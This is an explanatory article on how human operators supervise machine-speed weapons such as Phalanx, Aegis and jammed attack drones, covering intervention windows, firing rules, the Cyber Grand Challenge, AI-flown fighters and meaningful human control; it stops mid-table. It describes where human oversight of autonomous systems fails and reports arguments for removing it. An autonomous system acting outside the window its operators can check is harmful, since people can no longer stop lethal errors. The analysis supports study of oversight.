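# Human operators who can watch but not intervene in machine-speed combat

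## Why some combat decisions leave no time for a human

Machine-speed combat is fighting in which a weapon finds a target and fires on it in less time than a person needs to understand what is happening. Armed forces still put people in charge of these weapons. The operators prepare the machine, start it and watch, but for some or all of the action they cannot change the outcome. Operators of slower weapons can end up in the same position when the radio link fails or more is happening than anyone can follow.

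Many warships carry the Phalanx, a 20 mm Gatling gun, as a last defence against missiles. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the U.S. Navy, gives the purpose of such guns as responding automatically, faster than a human can react. The Phalanx has its own radars, so it can find targets without the rest of the ship. According to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), the gun by itself searches for, detects, evaluates and tracks threats, fires at them, and checks whether it has destroyed them. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about twenty seconds.

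The operator works from a local control panel or from a remote one in the ship's combat information centre. In manual mode, the system identifies a threat and displays a recommendation, and the operator fires the gun. In automatic mode, the computer classifies the target, opens fire and assesses the kill without anyone's approval. The operator can still break off an engagement with a manual override, but usually lacks the time to find a reason to do so.

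On 30 January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun against a cruise missile that Yemen's Houthi movement had fired into the Red Sea. The missile came within a nautical mile of the ship, according to *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Military Times, 2024). *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) puts the speed of such missiles at around 1,100 km/h, or roughly 300 metres a second, so they cover a nautical mile in about six seconds. According to the naval history site Naval Gazing, an older version of the gun takes about three seconds to react to a new target and opens fire at 2,000 yards, which at that speed is also about six seconds from impact. The target may appear on the operator's panel a little earlier, but the operator still has to notice it, doubt that it is a threat and act on that doubt, knowing that a mistaken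 order to hold fire lets a real missile through.

The gun can also fire at the wrong target. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material used to decoy missiles. The chaff fell between Missouri and the frigate USS Jarrett. Jarrett's crew had already made the choice that mattered when they set the ship's Phalanx gun to engage automatically. The gun locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of its rounds hit Missouri, as The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* recounts.

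### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons sort systems by what a person can do during an engagement, which is one use of a weapon against one target, from detection to impact. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but a person can stop it. Such a weapon is a supervised autonomous weapon. With a human out of the loop, a person can neither approve nor stop an engagement once the system is running. American Security Project's *Hyperwar* uses the Phalanx in autonomous mode as its example of a supervised autonomous weapon. In manual mode, the same gun's operator is in the loop.

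The US Defense Department divides weapons in much the same way in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. According to a congressional briefing reproduced in Danzin's *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, a teaching case for students of the laws of war, the directive's categories depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets and have little to do with how sophisticated the technology is, so a gun from 1980 can be more autonomous than a drone from 2026. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that US policy does not require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

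An override is any human command that changes or stops what the machine is doing. A veto is an override that cancels one engagement before the weapon fires; if the operator does nothing, the engagement goes ahead. An abort disarms or diverts a weapon already in flight, which is possible with some guided missiles but not with bullets. A Phalanx operator can therefore stop the gun but cannot abort rounds it has already fired.

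A veto or abort is effective only within the intervention window, which runs from when an operator could first notice an error to the last moment a stop command still works. The term "on the loop" doesn't specify how long that window is. A weapon counts as supervised whether its operator has a minute to stop it or half a second, but with half a second it is in practice much closer to a weapon with no supervisor.

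### Speed

The time to react is shortest with active protection systems such as Trophy and Iron Fist, which armoured vehicles carry against rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles. Sensors on the vehicle detect the incoming round, and a launcher fires at it just before it hits. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* gives the time for this in milliseconds. A grenade travelling at 300 metres a second covers 100 metres in a third of a second, not much longer than a person needs to press a button in response to a signal they are expecting. The crew can turn the system on or off but cannot control individual shots.

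Counter-rocket guns, such as a Phalanx adapted for use on land, protect bases by intercepting rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs within seconds of radar detection. Larger missile defences, such as the Aegis system on US warships and the land-based Patriot, also work in seconds, though their human supervisors can intervene. The best-known test of that supervision came in 2003, when Patriots shot down friendly aircraft.

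ARI, a US policy group, wants a compulsory pause before most machine-recommended strikes on people and vehicles. It exempts active protection and counter-rocket weapons because their engagement window is "a function of physics, not doctrine". That seems right for a grenade at 100 metres, but it is only partly right for a ship shooting at a missile many kilometres away.

Suppose a ship's radar stands 20 metres above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. The curve of the earth hides the missile until it is about 27.6 km away. This figure comes from the usual approximation for detection distance in kilometres, 4.12 × (√20 + √5), which takes heights in metres and allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere. The crew plans to intercept the missile 10 km from the ship, so the missile travels 17.6 km between detection and interception. The interceptor averages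 900 metres a second and takes 11.1 seconds to reach that point. The time available before launch is therefore the missile's flight time over the 17.6 km minus 11.1 seconds. The machine uses part of that time to turn several radar returns into a track, which is a stable estimate of the missile's position, course and speed.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile's flight from detection to meeting point | 58.8 s | 19.6 s |
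| Interceptor's flight to meeting point | 11.1 s | 11.1 s |
| Latest launch after detection | about 48 s | about 8.5 s |
| Machine forms a track (assumed) | 4 s | 4 s |
| Left for a person | about 44 s | about 4.5 s |

The inputs are illustrative and describe no particular ship, missile or interceptor. The 4 seconds is an assumption. The slower missile flies at about the speed Tollast reports for the Houthi missiles, and the faster one is supersonic.

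Tripling the missile's speed cuts the time left for a person to about a tenth, from 44 seconds to 4.5, because the interceptor's flight and the machine's processing take as long as before. With 44 seconds, an operator can study the track and ask a colleague about it, but 4.5 seconds is perhaps only enough to notice that a track has appeared. If the interceptor accepts an abort command, the operator can also use its 11 seconds of flight, which is longer than the whole period before launch against the fast missile. Aborting at the last moment is risky, though, because the missile is by then 11 seconds from the ship.

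Physics fixes the total time available, but naval doctrine sets the distance at which a ship tries to meet the missile, and so how much of that time comes before launch. A captain who is content to meet the fast missile at 5 km gains about 11 seconds before launch but loses most of the room for a second shot if the first one misses. Before the Gravely incident, US destroyers had intercepted Houthi missiles at eight miles or more, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. Such a missile needs about 40 seconds to fly that far. The official who spoke to Military Times would not discuss why the missile in the Gravely incident got so close. When the outer layers of defense miss, the decision passes to the innermost layer, which has the least time to act.

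### Lost contact

A person can follow a drone that flies for several minutes to its target. Its operator may have plenty of time to intervene but no means of doing so.

In Ukraine both armies jam the satellite navigation signals that drones use to determine their position and the separate radio links that carry video to the pilot and commands to the drone. A drone may get lost without satellite navigation. If the radio link is cut, the pilot can no longer see the drone's video or control it. Engineers have worked around both problems with onboard software.

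Russia has given its Geran attack drones stored images of terrain to navigate by, which they compare with the ground below, according to a Ukrainian defence adviser cited in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). The adviser warns that this makes the drones less dependent on signals that Ukraine can jam. This kind of navigation gets the drone to a place that a person has chosen, but does not select targets.

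Losing the radio link is harder to compensate for, because the link carries the pilot's judgement. The common solution is to automate the end of the flight. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, an article in a Norwegian engineering magazine, found in June 2026 that pilots were still flying the drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch to the target. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, describes the same arrangement: a person chooses the target, and the drone can then navigate, carry on under jamming and complete the strike. The person has no control once the link drops. If a civilian walks up to the target vehicle ten seconds later, nobody can abort the strike, and quite possibly nobody knows the civilian is there, because the video is lost too.

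The older, 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense directive required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned craft, if it lost communications, not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. Under this rule, a drone that lost contact could finish attacking a target its pilot had marked, but could not look for another target to attack.

How often drones cross that line in practice is uncertain. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters had attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years earlier with no connection to anyone. According to Smith's summary, the drones switched after launch to a mode that searched for targets inside a defined area. Operators later flew in other drones to look and found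 that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. The story is technically plausible, but Kokhanovskyy's word is the only public evidence for it, and he has a drone company to promote.

Kryzhanivska (2026), in the weekly newsletter *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russian drones with an autonomous guidance system struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026. She writes that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, using small computers that cost about $100, but this does not establish that the drones over Kyiv did so. In September, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that Russia and Ukraine had both fielded drones that use AI to recognise targets and guide themselves, but that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield. The Ukrainian news agency UNN similarly reported that month, in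 *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* (2026), that the technology helps drones under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator. Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception.

At the end of 2026, a human still usually chooses the target, but no human can interrupt the last part of the weapon's flight. The current US directive is meant to limit that period by requiring the weapon to complete its engagement within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. Otherwise, the weapon must terminate the engagement or obtain further input from the operator, which is impossible when the link is down.

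### Numbers

An operator with a working link and enough time for any single engagement can still lose control when too many happen at once. Attacks on this scale have become common in Ukraine. In the late August issue of the same newsletter, Kryzhanivska (2026) counted 96 strike drones and seven small cruise missiles in the attack of 28 August 2026, most of them aimed at Kyiv. About 70 per cent of the drones had jet engines, which also shortens the time available to engage each one. Ukraine was then sending more than 300 long-range drones a day at Russia, and President Zelensky wanted 1,000 a day.

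In the timing example, if eight of the slow missiles arrive together, a single operator has about five and a half seconds for each, hardly more than one fast missile allows. In practice the operator has even less time, because they also have to work out which of the eight to look at first.

Large numbers of drones also strain the people operating attack drones and interceptors. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, now under construction, that needs people only at the last step, "for now". If one person took five seconds to approve each drone, the last would wait more than five minutes. An operator who has to work faster than that will end up approving drones in groups, or approving whatever the system proposes.

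Speed, lost contact and numbers are separate problems that need different remedies. More operators can divide up a large group of slow targets, but they can't lengthen a half-second decision window. A longer-range radar gives operators more time to respond to a fast missile but doesn't help with a jammed drone. A control link that survives jamming restores the operator's ability to abort, but an operator who is also handling sixty other drones may still be too busy to use it.

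### Why militaries accept it

Waiting for a human to approve a defensive shot often means taking the hit. A crew that insisted on approving each shot of an active protection system would in effect have switched it off. These defences mostly shoot at machines and munitions, which makes a mistake less morally serious, but mistakes can still endanger people, as one did aboard USS Missouri.

US policy reflects this reasoning. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), supervised weapons that defend installations against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that come fast or in large numbers, do not need the senior-level review that other autonomous weapons go through. The exemption covers materiel targets, and the policy's 2012 text explicitly excluded selecting humans as targets.

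Lost communications are a different justification for acting without a human, and this one also covers attack. A drone that stops working whenever it is jammed is of little use against an enemy who jams everywhere. According to the congressional briefing in Danzin, the expected military benefit of lethal autonomous weapons is that they can operate where communications are degraded or denied. This argument applies to drones that hunt soldiers and vehicles, so it lacks the reassurance that the target is only a projectile. McAuliffe worries that battlefield incentives will entirely displace human decisions about proportionate force and the safety of non-combatants.

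Another argument is that competition will push humans out of some combat decisions. In 2017 John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, the founder of an AI company, described "hyperwar", in which humans make almost none of the decisions in the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The American Security Project takes up the idea and expects machines to make tactical decisions while people keep the strategic ones. On this view, waiting for human approval means losing to an enemy that doesn't wait, so each side has a reason to remove the delay first. This is a forecast, and Husain had such technology to sell. But even if it is wrong, the fear of being slower can change what a military buys.

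On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the US military's twelfth combatant command, the level of headquarters that directs forces from all the services (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, notes that a new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo the secretary can delegate existing powers if legislation does not come. The command's mission is to work with industry to quickly build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". That means large numbers of machines, and unless the number of operators grows at the same rate, each operator will have more to watch. The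 wording does not require the Pentagon to remove operators, and many unmanned systems have remote pilots.

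## What operators do before, during and after the action

Operators of a machine-speed weapon do most of their work before anything comes within range. They decide what the machine will treat as a target, where it may fire and whether it must wait for their permission. Once the action starts, they watch, and most changes they make affect only the next engagement. Afterwards, they find out what the machine hit and correct the settings.

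### Setting up Aegis

The Aegis system on US cruisers and destroyers links missile launchers and computers to a radar that can follow more than 100 tracks at once. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery 2019), a Naval War College paper by a US Navy commander, describes how a crew prepares the system. Before a deployment, the crew obtains the characteristics of the threats it is likely to meet in the region. It then enters "doctrine statements", if-then rules about radar tracks, into the computer.

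A rule can refer to a track's identity, position, height, course and speed, and to how close it will pass to the ship. It can also refer to the track's reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The crew also picks the sectors where the radar should search hardest. The crew should update the rules when the ship enters another region, because the threats there are different.

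*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) lists the four main settings of Aegis from least to most automatic.

| Setting | What the computer does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Shows the track and its data | Decides whether the track is friendly, unknown or hostile, and whether to fire |
| IFF, identification and drop-track rules | Sends IFF queries, assigns identities, removes false tracks such as weather from the display | Turns these rules on singly or together, and decides whether to fire |
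| Auto SM | Identifies threatening targets and alerts the crew | Orders the launch of a Standard Missile, the ship's interceptor |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any threat that meets the set parameters | Can halt the engagement |

Under Auto-Special, the crew authorises shots in advance by writing a firing rule and turning it on, and nobody orders each shot individually. Suppose the rule is to fire at any air track that is within 30 km, below 300 metres, faster than 250 metres a second, on course to pass within 2 km of the ship and not answering IFF. The next table applies this rule to four tracks. All the numbers are invented.

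| Track | Distance | Height | Speed | Will pass within | IFF reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile | 18 km | 5 m | 300 m/s | 0.2 km | None | Fires |
| Airliner | 25 km | 9,000 m | 240 m/s | 1 km | Civilian | Holds fire |
| Attack drone | 15 km | 100 m | 50 m/s | 0.5 km | None | Holds fire |
| Friendly fighter, IFF broken | 20 km | 150 m | 260 m/s | 1 km | None | Fires |

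The rule works for the missile and the airliner but fails for the drone and the fighter. The crew could cover the drone by lowering the minimum speed to 40 metres a second, but the rule would then also cover a friendly helicopter with a broken IFF set. It could protect the fighter by excluding the route back to the aircraft carrier from the firing zone, but a missile might come in along that route. The crew has to choose which mistakes to risk before it has seen any of the tracks.

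Failure of identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment is a realistic worry. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warns crews it may malfunction. If time is short and the correct reply doesn't come, the manual tells them to assume the contact is an enemy.

A real ship uses many rules at once, and one rule may assign an identity that another rule treats as a reason to fire. Aegis operators whom Montgomery interviewed distrusted automatic firing, partly because they did not understand how the rules interact. They also knew that a radar near a coast can report false contacts and miss real ones. A drop-track rule that removes slow, faint returns from the screen as weather could also remove a small drone, leaving the operator no track to question.

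### Orders, rehearsal and the decision to leave it off

Higher commanders limit the settings a crew can choose. They issue rules of engagement and airspace control orders, which reserve routes and zones for friendly aircraft. They also set a weapons control status. Under "weapons free" a crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly, and under "weapons tight" only at what it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold" it may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Someone on the ship has to turn these orders into settings. If headquarters moves an air route and nobody updates the zone in the computer, the system will keep applying the old zone.

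The crew also needs to know what nearby units plan to do. In 1991, USS Jarrett's Phalanx gun fired at chaff released by USS Missouri. To set up the gun well, Jarrett's crew would have had to ask what Missouri was going to release, and where.

By Montgomery's account, the US Navy's normal setting in 2019 was to leave automatic fire off. Navy doctrine put a deliberate human step between detection and launch. Part of that step was a key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch, which disables the missile launchers even when the doctrine statements would allow a launch. The operators told Montgomery that the decision to use lethal force belongs to a human, specifically the ship's commanding officer.

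Montgomery thinks this caution has become dangerous. The paper opens with an invented scene in which USS Nitze, on a peacetime patrol with Aegis set to wait for permission to fire, responds too late to a salvo of supersonic missiles. The scene depends on surprise, since a captain who expected the attack could have changed the setting an hour earlier, but captains do get surprised. To decide whether to turn on automatic fire, a captain has to forecast how likely an attack is in the next few hours and how many airliners and friendly aircraft will be nearby.

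The US Army made the opposite choice with Patriot, which has almost the same range of settings. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves little time to decide. After Patriots shot down friendly aircraft the following year, critics said Army training had emphasised "rote drills" at the expense of judgement.

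Drills make a crew quick at loading rules and changing modes. But if a rule fires automatically, the crew probably learns more from a rehearsal that includes airliners, damaged friendly aircraft and clutter, and then shows which of them the rule would have shot at. If the simulator shows that the rule would fire on a friendly aircraft whose IFF (identification friend or foe) has failed, the crew can redraw the zone before combat.

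### During the action

Once firing starts, the operators watch the tracks, the condition of the equipment and the ammunition. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors share the work of identifying an aircraft, and they can do it manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Other US warships have the Ship Self-Defense System, which combines reports from several sensors into one set of tracks. According to *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a copy of a Navy training manual, this system either recommends an engagement to the operators or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons, jams the attacker electronically and launches chaff or decoys by itself.

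Operators can use most of what they notice only to prepare for what comes next. If a radar is failing, they can ask another ship to cover that sector. If a track has the wrong identity, they can correct it before the system applies a rule to it. A Phalanx gun carries enough ammunition for about twenty seconds of fire, so an operator who has watched it engage two or three missiles may want a different weapon to engage the next one.

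Changing the mode also takes time. Suppose a gun in automatic mode begins a new engagement every five seconds, and three seconds into the first one the operator sees that it is shooting at a decoy. The operator takes another 15 seconds to work out the cause and switch the gun to manual mode. By then, at 18 seconds, the gun has begun three more engagements, and the first one the operator can affect is due at 20 seconds. An order to cease fire would take effect sooner, but it would also stop the gun from shooting at real missiles.

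### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking tournament between machines. The human teams' work ended when the tournament began. Seven teams competed for nearly $4 million, according to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). Each machine had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, attack its rivals' copies and repair its own. The machines stood on a stage with no connection to the outside, and a robotic arm moved discs of data out for scoring.

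Mayhem, a machine from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. Its team had programmed its tactics beforehand, as three members explain on the company's podcast (Vamosi, *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*). The game ran in five-minute rounds. Patching a program took it offline for a round and could slow it down afterwards, so a machine that patched everything lost points. The team had Mayhem patch only when there were signs that a rival could break in, for example when Mayhem had found the flaw itself within seconds. They also had it send rivals attacks that only crashed a program, hoping the rivals would waste a round on patching.

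Partway through the contest, Mayhem stopped submitting attacks and patches. The team noticed because it had built Mayhem to send something every round, if only to confuse the other competitors, and now there was no traffic. Otherwise the team could see only the machine's temperature and power use, and Mayhem was still drawing plenty of power. The team asked DARPA to reboot it. Mike Walker, who ran the contest, had the game paused and the equipment checked. The check found no fault in DARPA's hardware or software, so he refused. Mayhem "had simply stopped playing the game", he said, and under the rules of full autonomy DARPA had to allow that. The team assumed it had lost and began giving away its T-shirts.

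Mayhem crashed more than halfway through the contest but still won the $2 million first prize, Dark Reading reported at the time in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*. DARPA (2016) confirmed the result after an audit. The analyst fuzyll (2016) later went through DARPA's data in *The Only Winning Move* and found that Mayhem did nothing for about the last 30 of the 96 rounds. It finished with 270,042 points. By fuzyll's estimate, a machine that did nothing throughout would have scored 258,500 and come third.

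The round-by-round scores suggest that Mayhem's useful work ended even earlier. It last beat the hypothetical idle machine in the 38th round, so it earned its entire margin in the first two-fifths of the contest. This doesn't show when Mayhem broke down, because leaving a program alone was often the best move. The team's captain, Alex Rebert, said that being down was quite a good strategy, since few machines managed to attack anything. The estimate for the idle machine may also be too high, because it leaves out attacks that failed only because every rival had already patched.

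The builders still won the contest although they could not intervene, partly because the scoring system rewarded inactivity, whereas a ship gains nothing when its defences stop working.

### After the action

The team never established what had gone wrong. It had kept few logs, since the contest would happen only once and nobody could fix anything during it. One theory was that a disc in the main database had failed and slowed everything down. Contest officials apparently told the team that Mayhem was submitting answers for rounds that were already over, which would fit a growing backlog. Another team member thought the fault appeared only after many hours, and admitted that the team had never rehearsed a run that long.

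Weapon crews expect to fight again, so they have more reason to keep records. They first need to know what they hit. A Phalanx assesses its own kills, but the Ukrainian operators in the Bakhmut story had to send in other drones to look. After that, the crew can compare the log with the rules to see which rule the computer applied, what data it had at that moment, and which settings someone had changed during the action.

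A log can also show that the machine was not at fault. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The crew had reported a military aircraft descending. According to Kahn and colleagues, later analysis showed that Aegis had worked correctly and had identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing. If investigators had only had the crew's memories, they might well have looked for the fault in the radar, and correcting the radar would not have prevented another such mistake.

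Reviews vary greatly in speed. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 on the 2003 Patriot shootdowns and found fault with the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, describes a test team that updates an AI pilot from flight data and flies it again within hours. Quick correction is valuable in a war, but a hasty one can replace one mistake with another. For example, a crew that has just let a drone through will want to lower the minimum speed in its firing rule, but might then shoot down a helicopter. The crew could check for this by running the day's recorded tracks through the new rule before using it.

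### AI pilots and safety pilots

The aircraft in those tests was the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 fighter that the Air Force has modified so that software can fly it. AI agents flew it 21 times between December 2022 and September 2023, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). In September 2023 it spent two weeks in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), also gives 21 flights as the total, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the 21 flights came before the dogfights. The official total is probably safer to use.

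The two pilots in the X-62A's cockpit monitored its systems and switched between AI agents to compare them. They could disengage the AI and fly the aircraft themselves, but never had to. The Air Force has not disclosed how often the AI won.

The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart, which is hardly enough time for a pilot to recognise a wrong turn and correct it. The pilots' safety in the closest passes must have depended largely on earlier work. Engineers had added flight limits and combat training rules to agents that had learned to fight in simulation without them, and the tests started with defensive flying before moving to attacks. The pilots never had to use the switch, which is good evidence that this preparation worked but does not show that they could have saved the aircraft at the last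 moment.

A safety pilot also has a better fallback than most weapon operators, because a pilot who disengages the AI can still fly the aircraft. A Phalanx operator who stops the gun in the last seconds of an engagement cannot hit the missile by hand.

In April 2026, AI agents used live infrared data to steer the X-62A towards other aircraft and made 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). A parallel programme tested safety rules that keep the aircraft inside limits its users have set beforehand, roughly as a firing zone does for Aegis (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*).

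In July DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, fitted with a conversion kit under the VENOM programme. The pilot on board monitors the agent and can flip a switch to take control or hand it back. DARPA next plans to have pilots command teams of uncrewed aircraft.

### Teaming

The Air Force is already testing this with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. In a test on 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot controlled an MQ-20 drone in flight from a tablet in the cockpit, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025). Lockheed Martin (2025) describes the command as an order to carry out a specific mission profile; the pilot did not steer the drone. Braxton Rehm of L3Harris, which supplied the radios, told Janes that the aim was a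 connection that needed no action from operators on the drone's side or on the ground.

A year later an F-22 pilot did much the same with the FQ-44, one of the new drones. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) compares the pilot to a quarterback giving high-level directives. F-22s are to be the first aircraft to control these drones from the air (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*). *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reports that by early December the other new type, the YFQ-42, had launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay in a test.

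The Air Force and its suppliers call this "teaming", and the pilot's role in it differs from a supervisor's. A supervisor watches the machine and stops it if it goes wrong, as the X-62A's safety pilots did. F-22 pilots with a drone wingman must also fly their own aircraft and follow the battle, so they give the drone a task and rely on it to do its share while they attend to other things. DARPA (2023) describes research that measures how far pilots trust an AI agent to handle a dogfight while they concentrate on managing the wider battle.

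Teaming gives a person more control over what the machine does next than a Phalanx operator has, because the person assigns each new task. It also leaves less attention for checking how the machine carries out the previous one. The term "teaming" doesn't specify who decides to fire. A pilot who picks a target and approves the missile is in the loop, but one who sends the drone to patrol an area and choose its own targets is on the loop at best. If that pilot is too busy to watch the drone, the supervision is only nominal.

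### What the display has to show

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, said on 1 December 2026 that a "massive cognitive load" was overwhelming operators. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that Cropsey wants something like a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use. He thinks decisions about what to shoot should be largely intuitive for the person in the middle of the fight.

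Much of what a weapon display traditionally shows, such as a picture of the missile in flight, is of little use to an operator who has no abort command and can affect only later engagements. The operator needs to see which mode and rules are in force, and which rule triggered the current engagement, because the mode and the rules can still be changed. A list of the tracks that the same rule will fire at next, with the time left to remove each one, would also help. In the example of the gun that fires every five seconds, the list would show at once that the operator could no longer stop the next three engagements but could still stop the fourth. Operators can plan more easily when ammunition is shown as a number of engagements instead of a number of rounds.

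The display should also make errors easy to see. On the Vincennes, the system had the right information, but the crew still reported the opposite. An arrow for climbing or descending is harder to misread under stress than a column of changing altitude figures. Mayhem's team saw healthy figures for power and temperature while the machine was producing nothing. The team noticed the problem when a message that should have come every round was missing. A weapon could send a similar regular signal, and its display could count the tracks removed by drop-track rules, so that a sudden jump would prompt someone to look.

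This conflicts with Cropsey's wish for simplicity. A phone can hide its workings because its owner rarely has to doubt them, but part of an operator's job is to doubt the machine. Designers could keep the main screen simple and show details only where the evidence conflicts, as when a track labelled "hostile" is climbing away along an airliner's route. But somebody would have to decide in advance what counts as a conflict, and the operator would see details only for the conflicts that the designers foresaw.

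## The view that a person must have time to stop each attack

A clear display does not help an operator who has half a second to read it, so many critics of autonomous weapons conclude that armed forces should use such a weapon only if a person can judge each attack as it happens and still has time to stop it. They usually call this meaningful human control, which requires a person to have enough understanding of a weapon's use, and enough time and means, to direct or stop it.

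### Where the phrase comes from

In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence considered a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the drone fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the software properly assessed the laws of war. Two years later a junior defence minister promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. The British weapons-law group Article 36 replied in *Killer Robots* (2013) that the promise would mean little until the government defined control. Someone always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so if that counted as control, every weapon would be under human control.

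Article 36 called instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The people who plan and carry out an attack would need to know the target area, why the machine had proposed each target and what the weapon would do there. A person would have to deliberately start the attack, and those responsible would have to answer for the outcome. These requirements did not include the ability to stop an attack until three years later, when Article 36 (2016) added "a potential for timely intervention", mainly for weapons that work by themselves for longer periods.

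An attack can include several shots at several targets, so whether a person has time to stop each attack depends on where one ends and the next begins. A ship's crew might treat three Phalanx engagements in fifteen seconds as a single attack, which it approved by turning the gun on. Article 36 accepts some grouping but wants it limited in time and space. Otherwise a commander could approve a whole operation once and leave every later choice to the machine.

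In *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) noticed early on that people were dropping the last three words from the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Without those words, two governments can both support meaningful human control while one means control over each strike and the other means control over the weapon system in general.

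### Why limits set in advance are not enough

A commander has to judge whether an attack would do excessive harm to civilians compared with its military advantage, and both can change within minutes. Human Rights Watch (2025) therefore wants people to exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before". Article 36 adds that a commander's knowledge of an area goes out of date while the weapon operates there, and that larger areas are harder to know. However carefully operators plan an attack, they cannot update a drone that has lost its link if a civilian then walks up to the target.

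Supporters also hold that the law places duties on people, who cannot hand them over to software. A programmer can make a weapon fire at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles, but Article 36 argues that the weapon is then only carrying out a process, and that a person must still decide whether that process is lawful against a particular target at a particular time.

ARI makes a more practical argument about machine learning. Aegis follows rules that engineers can read and trace, but a neural network learns its own rules from examples and can be confidently wrong about anything that doesn't resemble them. Engineers first trained Maven, a US military system that picks out objects in drone and satellite images, on pictures from the Middle East. It was of little use in Ukraine until they added Ukrainian ones. An enemy can also cause such errors deliberately. Researchers have made an image-recognition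 system read a stop sign as a speed limit by sticking tape on the sign.

A person would still see a stop sign. People and machines make different mistakes, so one may catch the other's, and this is probably the best practical reason for having somebody look. But an operator who sees only the label "speed limit, 94 per cent", and not the sign itself, will make the same mistake as the machine.

### The usual conditions

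Supporters of meaningful human control mostly ask for the five conditions in the table, though they word them differently. The table also shows how the conditions apply to two weapons from earlier sections.

| Condition | Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Attack drone that has lost its link |
|---|---|---|
| A trained operator who understands the weapon and its surroundings | Usually yes | Yes, but the pilot can no longer see the surroundings |
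| A working means of intervention | Yes, the manual override | No |
| Enough time to use it | Rarely | Perhaps, but to no effect |
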